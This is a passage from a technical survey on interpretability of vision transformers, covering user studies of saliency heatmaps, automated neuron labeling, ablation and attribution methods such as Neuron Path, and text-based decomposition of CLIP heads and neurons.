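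| Training material | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM made this visible, and people's average accuracy rose from about 62% to 82%. On leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart, every method helped a little. On ImageNet images, half of which the model had misclassified, no method helped.

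Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would be useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The table supports this for two of the three tasks, but in the leaf task the unrelated heatmap did no harm.

Other studies found similarly limited benefits. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the object or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that relevance propagation maps helped people learn about some features the network responded to, but helped them very little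 in predicting its output for new images.

Baer and colleagues tested how much a heatmap's correctness matters when people cannot rely on recognizing objects. They showed 200 people artificial curves instead of images. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the mark so that it covered only part of the stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new curves with the heatmaps visible.

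| Overlap of the heatmap with the true location | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. Once a heatmap is fairly accurate, small improvements in faithfulness may therefore make no practical difference to users. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The study used no images or trained network, so the exact percentages should not be applied to ViTs.

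Many user studies measure people's opinions of a heatmap or how well they perform a task with it, rather than whether it reflects the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 people name the object in an image that showed only the highlighted regions. As with localization tests, a map can do well on this task by covering the object, even if the model relied on other parts of the image. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in a study of 166 people. Which method was best depended on whether the methods were judged by user ratings, user performance or mathematical measures.

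### Matching the test to the question

Some of these disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on what a heatmap is for, which makes it hard to say what a good one is.

| Question | Suitable test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change when the top patches disappear? | Deletion and insertion, compared with a random order | Whether another fill would give the same ranking |
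| Do higher scores go with larger effects? | SaCo, or correlation with the effect of removing each part | The role of patches that can replace each other |
| Does the map depend on what the network learned? | Randomized weights or labels | Whether the map is correct |
| Can the method find a cause that researchers already know? | Planted cues and synthetic images | Whether it also works on ordinary photographs |
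| Does the map find the object? | Mask-based localization, compared with a central blob | Whether the model used the object |
| Can people anticipate the model's behavior? | Predicting its output for new images | Whether failures come from the map or the reader |

To test whether a pelican classifier relies on water, one could replace the lake with a meadow in one copy of a photograph and the bird with more lake in another. If the pelican logit falls without the lake but stays high without the bird in many photographs, a faithful heatmap should rank the water highly in the originals.

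## What a neuron responds to

A heatmap that correctly ranks the water highly doesn't show what the network detected there. It could be ripples, the color blue or a whole lake, for example. Neuron-role analysis usually starts by describing what activates individual neurons. Researchers often average a neuron's activations over the tokens, or take the highest, to get one number per image. They then describe the neuron by the images or patches for which this number is high.

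### Top images and synthetic images

The simplest way to describe what a neuron responds to is with examples. Researchers run a large collection of images through the model and display those that activate the neuron most, along with a map of its activation at each patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in layer 5 of a ViT whose top image shows a lizard on a gravel road. The activation was high on almost all the gravel and low on the lizard, so naming the neuron after the lizard, the most obvious object, would have been a mistake.

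Patch maps are less useful for things that always occur together. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out that the top images for a neuron sensitive to feathers would probably all show birds. A viewer could hardly tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks, claws or the sky behind the birds.

Activation maximization tries to isolate the cause by synthesizing an image. It starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels. In Ghiasi and colleagues' version, the result for neuron $i$ is

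$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k}\Big[\sum_p a_{i,p}\big(\tau_k(x)\big) - \lambda\,\text{TV}\big(\tau_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_{i,p}$ is the neuron's activation at patch $p$, and $\tau_k$ is a random alteration that shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, changes its colors and adds noise. The total variation TV adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so subtracting it discourages speckle. The optimization takes 400 steps, each with eight newly altered copies of the image. Without such constraints, gradient ascent tends to produce adversarial patterns that activate the neuron but are meaningless to a viewer.

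### Neurons compared with keys and queries

Ghiasi and colleagues first applied this method to the keys, queries and values of attention. The results were mostly fine-grained, repetitive patterns, and those from early layers looked much like those from deep ones. When applied to the 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer, the method produced recognizable textures and objects. It also worked on DeiT, Swin and other variants. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network has to pack too many concepts into the 768 entries of a key, query or value, whereas the wider MLP layer has room to represent them separately.

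They did not test this explanation, and the architecture offers another. If one rotates a head's queries and keys by the same orthogonal matrix $U$, the attention scores stay exactly the same:

$$(qU)(kU)^\top = q\,UU^\top k^\top = qk^\top$$

The output matrix can likewise undo a rotation of the values. A single entry of a key or value therefore has no special role in the computation, and little in training pushes it to align with one concept. But GELU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the output.

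Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel doubt the synthetic images generated for ViTs. They found that one step adds so much noise that the procedure amounts to a random search for activating images, and that with less noise the results became unintelligible again. They therefore left synthetic images out of their tests on ViTs. Ghiasi and colleagues show the real images that activate a neuron most next to each synthetic one, which provides some check on the synthetic images.

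### Matching activations to labeled regions

Looking at pictures of 36,864 neurons is impractical, so several methods assign labels automatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit of a convolutional network as a detector and compared it with Broden, a dataset in which people and software had labeled the pixels with objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each unit they kept only the top 0.5% of activations over all locations, which gives a mask $M(x)$ for each image. They then compared it with the region $L_c(x)$ labeled as concept $c$:

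$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 10, 6 and 4 patches in three images, the label "water" covers 40, 20 and 0, and the mask and label overlap on 8, 4 and 0. The overlaps sum to 12 and the combined areas to 42 + 22 + 4 = 68, so the score is 12/68, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04.

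The small masks make it hard for large concepts to pass that seemingly lenient cutoff. If a color covers 20% of all pixels, even a unit whose mask lies entirely within that color scores only about 0.005/0.20 = 0.025.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They randomly rotated the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, and undoing it would leave the predictions unchanged. Yet the rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did, so individual units in that layer were much easier to label than arbitrary mixtures of them.

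### Matching activations to text

*Network Dissection* can find only concepts that someone has labeled pixel by pixel. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the labels with CLIP. One supplies any set of images and any list of words, and CLIP estimates the probability $p(t\mid x)$ that word $t$, out of the whole list, describes image $x$. In the simpler of their two main formulas, the score of a word for a neuron with top images $B$ is

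$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x\in B}\log p(t\mid x) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The term $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits neurons in general. To estimate it, the method multiplies the word's probabilities over each neuron's own top images and averages these products over the layer's neurons. Suppose a neuron's top three images show a pelican on a lake, a duck on a pond and a gull over the sea, and $\lambda$ is 1.

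| Word | Pelican | Duck | Gull | Product | Layer average $p(t)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| water | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | log 6 = 1.79 |

The neuron gets the label "water" even though "bird" fits the images better, because "bird" also fits many other neurons in the layer. The same neuron could get a different label in a layer with fewer neurons that "bird" fits.

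A single image that doesn't fit a word can bring the product of probabilities close to zero, and the right number of top images varies between neurons. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version therefore uses 100 images and treats membership in the top set as uncertain. It replaces each $p(t\mid x)$ with $1 + m\,(p(t\mid x) - 1)$, where $m$ falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. An image that doesn't fit the word at all then multiplies the product by at least 0.002.

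Each output unit of a classifier stands for one class, so its correct label is known. On a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name for 95% of the output units. With a list of 20,000 common English words, the average similarity between its labels and the class names was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for *Network Dissection*. Hidden neurons are a harder case because a correct one-word label may not exist.

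The method also labeled 46 of 118 dog units with the correct breed, using photographs that included no dogs. This works because CLIP and the classifier respond to these photographs in similar ways, so the labels partly reflect CLIP's associations. Wang and colleagues object to this dependence on an outside model.

### Changes with depth and language supervision

Ghiasi and colleagues' synthetic images show edges and textures in early layers, then parts of objects and finally whole objects in deeper layers, much as in convolutional networks. The patch maps stay local until the last layer. In that layer, one neuron that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image, so its map no longer showed where the cart was.

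Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, measured this progression by running CLIP-Dissect on every layer of four ViTs trained in different ways. Colors were the most common kind of label in the first layer but rare in the last, while objects, plants and animals became dominant. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many. In the first layer of the ViT trained on labeled images, 19 units received the label "green".

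They labeled the 768 outputs of each MLP, which are sums over all 3,072 neurons, so the figures describe the layers' output rather than neurons as defined here. They also discarded every unit whose label fit worse than its layer's average, leaving about 41%. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the analysis can't show whether late layers are easier to interpret than early ones.

Training with text seems to produce neurons that respond to more abstract concepts. In layer 10 of a CLIP-trained ViT, Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron whose synthetic image resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated it most showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, and they interpret the concept as morbidity. Another neuron responded to disco balls, loudspeakers, record players and a performer, which suggests music. Others seemed to correspond to phrases in captions, such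 as "from above".

These are selected examples, but the larger survey by Dorszewski and colleagues is consistent with them. About a quarter of the labeled units in CLIP's late layers were named for activities, such as golf or cooking, a higher share than in the other three models. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest this is because captions often mention what people are doing.

### Writing and testing descriptions

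One word often isn't enough to describe what a neuron responds to. MILAN, a method that Oikarinen and Weng used for comparison, trains a model on captions that people wrote for sets of top images, then uses it to generate a phrase for each new neuron. Some of its phrases were very accurate, but many were too general, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that responded to buses.

Large language models can also test the descriptions they write. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which researchers developed for units inside language models. One model writes a description based on inputs that activate the unit. A model then uses only the description to predict the unit's response to other inputs, and the description's score is the accuracy of these predictions. OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to simulate the activations. EleutherAI's Delphi system,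 from 2024, reduced the cost about 150-fold by having the model predict only which inputs activate the unit.

Predicting a neuron's activation on new images from its label is a stricter test than checking the label against the top images. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the label "animal" fits its top ten photographs, but it would wrongly predict a high activation for cats and pelicans.

### Labels beyond the top images

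Most human checks of vision neurons have used only the top images, those that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons in two convolutional networks against ten top images each. The labels fit 65.5% of the neurons, with partial matches counted as half. In a larger online study, raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they were rather generous, since they gave randomly chosen words 2.61.

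Oikarinen and Weng also checked images further down the ranking for some of the most interpretable neurons. The labels usually fit images from the top 0.1%, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. Color labels fit these lower-ranked images better than object labels did.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so a perfect detector of one class would run out of matching images after the top 0.1%. Still, the neuron's activation on the next 2,000 images also feeds into the network's calculations, and the label gives little idea of what causes that activation.

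A label can also name something that often appears with the feature a neuron responds to, rather than the feature itself. In an early layer, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably responds to stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably responds to blue. It missed a neuron for white backgrounds.

Such errors matter if someone uses the labels to explain a prediction. If a neuron that responds to stripes is labeled "zebra", its activity on a photograph of a striped awning would look like a mistake by the network rather than an error in the label.

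### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, but the images that activate it most may show only one of them. Suppose a ViT neuron activates at about 5 on pelican bills and 4 on the sails of boats. If the dataset contains enough pelicans, all ten top images show bills, and the neuron gets the label "bill". In an image of a lake with both a pelican and a sailboat, a reader could then easily attribute activation caused by the sail to the bill.

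Measurements on DeiT-III, a ViT trained on ImageNet, show how broadly neurons respond. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, selected the 50 neurons in the last layer with the largest estimated effect on each of 100 classes. For each neuron, let $P(c)$ be the share of its peak activation that falls on images of class $c$. The spread over classes is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

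which is 0 for a neuron that responds to a single class and 6.91 for one that responds equally to all 1,000. The average was 3.23, the same as for a neuron that responds equally to about 25 classes, since $e^{3.23} \approx 25$. These neurons still carried information about their own class. On average, the activation of a single neuron separated the class from other images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85.

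High entropy alone doesn't make a neuron polysemantic, because the 25 classes could all be breeds of dog. Whether things are unrelated also depends on which concepts the observer accepts. The CLIP neuron that responds to skulls, zombies and weapons looks polysemantic to someone who sorts images by appearance, but not to someone who accepts "morbidity" as one concept.

Fine-tuning changes these measurements even when accuracy changes little. Further training on ImageNet lowered DeiT-III's accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%. Neurons selected in the same way then had an average entropy of 3.40, and their average separation score fell to 0.77. Descriptions made before fine-tuning may therefore need rechecking afterwards.

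### Whether people can predict activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured how well people understand a unit by having them predict its activation. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images activated it more. The study covered 767 units in nine models, including two ViTs, and about 30 people judged each unit.

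People who saw photographs as examples were correct about 80% of the time in every model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as how much it improves people's predictions compared with having no explanation. People with no examples could only guess, so the photographs improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model where the study compared them.

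None of the larger models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network with 6.8 million parameters, and the ViTs were slightly harder. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a decline in interpretability was weak at this stage.

The 80% accuracy also depended on an easy test, because both new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two convolutional networks with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

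Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations. This makes the test fairer, because separate peaks would have suggested that the less extreme images belonged to a mode of behavior the examples didn't cover. Units could still be polysemantic, since activations for bills and for sails could overlap and form a single peak.

Human tests are expensive. Covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of examples $E$, with plus signs for high activation and minus signs for low. The estimated probability of a correct choice rises with

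$$\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

For example, if the similarities are 0.6 and 0.3 for the high-activation image and 0.4 and 0.5 for the other, the result is (0.6 − 0.3) + (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.4. This is positive, so the choice is probably correct. Averaged over 20 such tasks, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. It also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

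They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet's the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, which fits the idea that when a network has more units, each one has to represent fewer concepts.

In a ResNet-50 they trained themselves, the score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

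The automated score favors neurons whose top images look alike. A neuron that responds to "music" would probably score low, even if a person who guessed the concept could predict its activations well. Some of the apparent loss of interpretability in accurate models may therefore occur because their neurons respond to more abstract concepts rather than because they lack a clear meaning.

### Response without effect

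Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron doesn't explain how the neuron affects the network's output. Suppose two neurons have the same top images and the same label, and both have an activation of 3 at the class token for photographs of dogs. Each unit of activation directly adds 0.4 to the dog logit for the first neuron and nothing for the second, whose output vector is orthogonal to the dog class weights. The first neuron therefore directly contributes 1.2 to the logit and the second contributes 0. The second might still affect the logit through later layers, but only an intervention such as ablation could establish that.

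Oikarinen and Weng's results on ResNet-50 show that a unit's label can be a poor guide to its effect on the classification. In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution to a class is its activation times a weight. For each image, they took the unit that contributed most to the predicted class and guessed the class from that unit's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with labels from CLIP-Dissect, 3.4% with Network Dissection and 2.3% with MILAN. Wrong labels explain some of the failures, but Oikarinen and Weng also note that the top contributor often has a completely different role from the class it supports.

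Across the two million weights in the final layer, units tended to have larger weights to classes whose names resembled the units' labels. The correlation was only 0.12, so a label such as "dog" is weak evidence that the unit raises the logit of a dog class.

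## What a neuron does to the prediction

To find out how a neuron affects a prediction, researchers either trace its output to the logits or change its activation and rerun the rest of the network. The two approaches can disagree because later layers respond to the change and other neurons can make up for a missing one. In one ViT, removing the most influential neuron a search found in each layer lowers accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. In a CLIP model, switching off about ten neurons that respond to no particular object lowers accuracy by almost 16 points.

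### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron's direct effect on a logit is the direct contribution described earlier, which depends on the neuron's activation at the class token and how well its output vector matches the class weights. The neuron also has an indirect effect, because what it adds to the residual stream changes the outputs of later attention heads and MLPs. Its total effect combines the two.

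Suppose a neuron in layer 9 directly adds 1.2 to the pelican logit. Setting its activation to zero at every token and rerunning the later layers lowers the logit from 10 to 9.5, so the neuron's total effect is 0.5 and its indirect effect is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. A later layer may have been subtracting part of the neuron's contribution, or another neuron may have become more active once this one was set to zero, but we can't tell which from these two numbers.

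### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many images. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 and is 2.5 on the pelican photograph, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit. If ablating the neuron doesn't change what later layers add, zero ablation lowers the logit by 1.0, which is the neuron's whole contribution. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.2, which is how much more the neuron contributes on this photograph than on average.

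Neither zero nor the mean is a neutral replacement for a neuron's activation, just as no fill color is neutral for a missing patch. If a neuron is active on every image, setting it to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Using the mean causes a similar problem when a neuron's activation is usually either 0 or 4, because the average of 2 almost never occurs.

Researchers also have to decide whether a change to one part of the model may affect the computations in later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the MLPs' direct contributions in CLIP with averages without letting the change affect later layers.

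### Integrated Gradients for neurons

Knowledge attribution, a method from research on language models, applies Integrated Gradients to a single neuron. It raises the activation from zero to its actual value $\bar a$ and accumulates the gradient of the class probability $F$ along the way:

$$\text{Attr}(a) = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\,d\alpha = F(\bar a) - F(0)$$

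The second equality holds because only one number changes along the path. Knowledge attribution is therefore the effect of zero ablation on the probability, so two runs of the model are enough to compute it exactly. Integrated Gradients is more useful when several activations change together, because it divides the total change in probability among them.

Conductance moves the whole image from a baseline to the photograph instead, and credits a neuron with the part of the output's change that passes through it:

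$$\text{Cond}(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

A neuron whose activation stays at 2 all the way from the blank image to the photograph has a conductance of zero, even if zero ablation would change the prediction. The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the change in the output if all information passes through those neurons, but in a ViT they don't, because the residual stream carries part of the change around the MLP.

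Wang and colleagues used knowledge attribution to find the five most important neurons for each image in two models, ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16. Both models split images into 16-pixel patches, have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and finished their training on ImageNet. In earlier training, ViT-B-16 learned from labels, while MAE-B-16 learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. Although the models have nearly the same structure, their distributions of important neurons over the layers were almost inverted, so layers with many such neurons in one model tended to have few in the other.

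Wang and colleagues also conclude that an explanation should include at least one important neuron from every layer. They compare this to the human visual pathway, where the nerves between the eye and the visual cortex matter as much as the eye and the cortex. The comparison is weak for a ViT, because information in the residual stream can pass a layer without any of that layer's neurons acting on it.

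### Neuron Path

Neuron Path, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, selects one neuron per layer and scores them together. Let $\bar a_1, \dots, \bar a_N$ be the actual activations of the neurons selected in the first $N$ layers, and let $F$ be the probability of the image's label. Their joint attribution score is

$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar a_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar a_1,\dots,\alpha\bar a_N)}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

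In practice they replace the integral with 20 steps. The search for the path is greedy:

1. Score every neuron in layer 1 and keep the best one.
2. Score every neuron in layer 2 together with the neuron already chosen, and keep the one that gives the highest joint score.
3. Continue to the last layer without revising earlier choices.

For ViT-B-16, the search scores 36,864 candidates per image, while the number of possible paths is about $7 \times 10^{41}$. The search can miss the best path because a neuron that scores second in layer 1 might work better with neurons in later layers.

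The joint attribution score, as published, also lacks completeness. For example, if $F = a_1 + 2a_2$ and the activations are 1 and 3, then $F$ is 7. Integrated Gradients multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds the products, which gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The joint score multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, which gives (1 + 3) × (1 + 2) = 12.

This can change which neuron the search selects. Suppose the neuron from layer 1 has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1. In layer 2, neuron C has an activation of 3 but a gradient of 0, because it has no effect on the output, while neuron D has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. Adding C gives a score of (1 + 3) × (1 + 0) = 4 and adding D gives (1 + 1) × (1 + 0.5) = 3, so the search picks C.

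The score also can't be a share of the output, because its reported average for ViT-L-32, a larger model, is 1.0086, and a probability can't change by more than 1. A complete version of the score would equal the drop in probability when all the selected neurons are set to zero together (a joint zero ablation).

### Removing and doubling a path

Wang and colleagues compared Neuron Path with two other ways of selecting one neuron per layer. One takes the most active neuron, and the other, Influence Pattern, follows the strongest chain of gradients from the image through successive neurons. Neuron Path had by far the highest joint attribution score on every model. On ViT-B-16, it scored 0.408, compared with 0.041 for Influence Pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected, because Neuron Path's search maximizes that score.

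Changing the neurons is a better test. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after setting the selected neurons to zero or doubling them.

| Model | Most active, removed | Influence Pattern, removed | Neuron Path, removed | Neuron Path, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | +5.02 |
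| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | +7.28 |

In the three models trained on labels, removing the most active neuron from every layer made almost no difference, so high activation is a poor sign of importance. Neuron Path found neurons that matter more, despite the flaw in its score. In MAE-B-16, removing just 12 of the 36,864 neurons caused a loss of 26.5 points. Yet MAE-B-16 had the lowest joint attribution score of the four models, 0.0095, so the score can't be used to compare how much models depend on their paths.

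The comparison omits knowledge attribution, the method whose limits motivated the joint score. Selecting the neuron with the highest individual score in each layer might have worked as well, so the comparison doesn't show how much the joint calculation adds.

Neuron Path also uses each image's correct label to select neurons, because $F$ in its published definition is the probability of that label. The formulas for the other two methods don't include a class, so part of Neuron Path's lead may come from using the label.

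Using the label to select neurons matters even more for doubling. Suppose a model gives "impala" and "ibex" similar probabilities for a photograph of an impala. The search finds neurons that raise the probability of "impala", and doubling them makes "impala" the prediction. Starting the search from "ibex" would probably make "ibex" the prediction instead. The gain of 2.04 points suggests that the selected neurons can push the prediction towards a chosen class. It doesn't show that the model had given good evidence too little weight, or that doubling could improve a classifier on images without labels.

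### Shared paths and pruning

Paths for images of the same class often shared neurons. Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths of a class's 50 validation images, then computed the cosine similarity between the counts for each pair of classes. In their examples, classes with similar meanings had similar counts. They give no overall measure of how closely similarity in meaning matches similarity in counts.

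The label also complicates this result, because related classes probably have similar class weights. Separate searches for the neurons that support each class could therefore find many of the same neurons, even in a single image. Running both searches on the same photographs would show how much of the similarity comes from the images.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a ViT can work with only a few neurons. For each class, they used 40 images to select the neurons that appeared most often in each layer. They set some or all of the other neurons to zero and classified the remaining 10 images. Accuracy stayed high with five neurons per layer and fell when they kept more. They conclude that most neurons are redundant or even harmful. Their pruned models reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 9.96% for ViT-Slim, an existing compression method.

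Each test image went through a network pruned for its own class, so these figures don't describe a usable classifier. Someone with an unlabeled photograph wouldn't know which of the 1,000 pruned networks to use. The choice of neurons may also reveal the answer, since a network that keeps only neurons that favor "pelican" may predict "pelican" for almost any image. That would fit the surprising finding that keeping more neurons lowered accuracy. Running photographs of trucks through the pelican network would test this. ViT-Slim also had very little training data.

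### What CLIP's attention heads write

In CLIP, text can describe what a component contributes without anyone choosing a class in advance. The last four attention layers make most of the direct contributions to CLIP's image vector, so Gandelsman and colleagues labeled the heads in those layers with a method called TextSpan. TextSpan takes a head's outputs for many images and a pool of 3,498 image descriptions. It picks the description whose text vector accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that vector's direction from the outputs and the other text vectors, and repeats. Because TextSpan looks for variation, it would not label a head "water" if the head added the same amount of "water" for every image.

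Many heads had a theme. The first descriptions for one head in CLIP ViT-L were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, while those for other heads concerned colors, numbers of objects, letters or places. Replacing each head's output with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and everything else with averages, lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.8%, so the descriptions capture most of what the classification uses. Other heads had no clear theme, and Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may have a coherent role only in combination with others.

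On Waterbirds, the dataset with misleading backgrounds, they removed the heads they had linked to location. As a control, they removed ten random heads in five trials, and they report the best trial.

| Accuracy on the worst group (%) | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads kept | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads removed, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

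Removing random heads also helped two of the models, so not all of the improvement comes from identifying the right heads. But removing the location heads worked clearly better than random removal in every case, which is good evidence that their labels describe something the model uses.

### Second-order effects of CLIP neurons

Neurons need another approach, because CLIP's MLPs contribute little directly. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed each neuron's output through the later attention heads to the image vector. For neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$, this second-order effect is

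$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i}\big(a_{n,i}\,A_i^{(\ell',h)}\big)\big(o_n\,W_V^{(\ell',h)}W_O^{(\ell',h)}P\big)$$

Here $a_{n,i}$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, $A_i^{(\ell',h)}$ is the class token's attention to that token in a later head, and $P$ is the matrix that maps the class token into the space shared with text. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second is a fixed vector that represents how the head transforms the neuron's output.

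Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at a patch of the pelican's bill, a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, and the dot product of the fixed vector with the text vector for "pelican" is 1.5. This route adds 2 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the match with "pelican" before normalization. The neuron's full second-order effect is the sum of these contributions over all patches and later heads, including those from patch tokens, which the neuron's direct effect leaves out.

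In CLIP ViT-B-32, neurons' second-order effects were concentrated in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a neuron's second-order effect with its average. Accuracy dropped clearly when they did this on the 100 images where the effect was largest, but hardly changed when they did it on all other images.

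A neuron's effects also pointed in roughly the same direction from image to image. In layer 9, a single direction explained 48% of the variance in a neuron's effects, and keeping only this direction for each neuron in a layer barely reduced accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. One neuron's top descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, and its top words included "motorhome" and "yacht", so it is polysemantic in what it contributes to the output as well as in what activates it.

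They used these mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found words that influential neurons associated with the wrong class, then had an image generator draw the right class with those things. CLIP classified 22.7% of these dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the neurons were chosen at random. For four other pairs the rate was 5% to 8%, still higher than with random neurons. Errors on new images are stronger evidence for the descriptions than a good match with a neuron's top images, although most of the pictures did not cause an error.

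The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out a neuron's influence on where later heads attend. It also leaves out any effect the neuron has through later MLPs.

### Components of other vision transformers

Most ViTs have no text encoder, and in many, the final image vector is not a simple sum over heads and patches. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi address both problems in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. Their software traces the network's recorded operations backward to split the final image vector into contributions from heads and MLPs, including those in Swin and MaxViT. A separate linear map for each component then translates its contribution into CLIP's space. Training keeps these maps close to rotations so that features prominent in a component stay prominent after translation.

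The translation is only approximate. It can be checked for DeiT, which has its own class weights. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten class descriptions exactly matched those from the class weights, compared with 8% when a single map was used for all components. Some of the other descriptions were near matches, but the label of any one component warrants caution.

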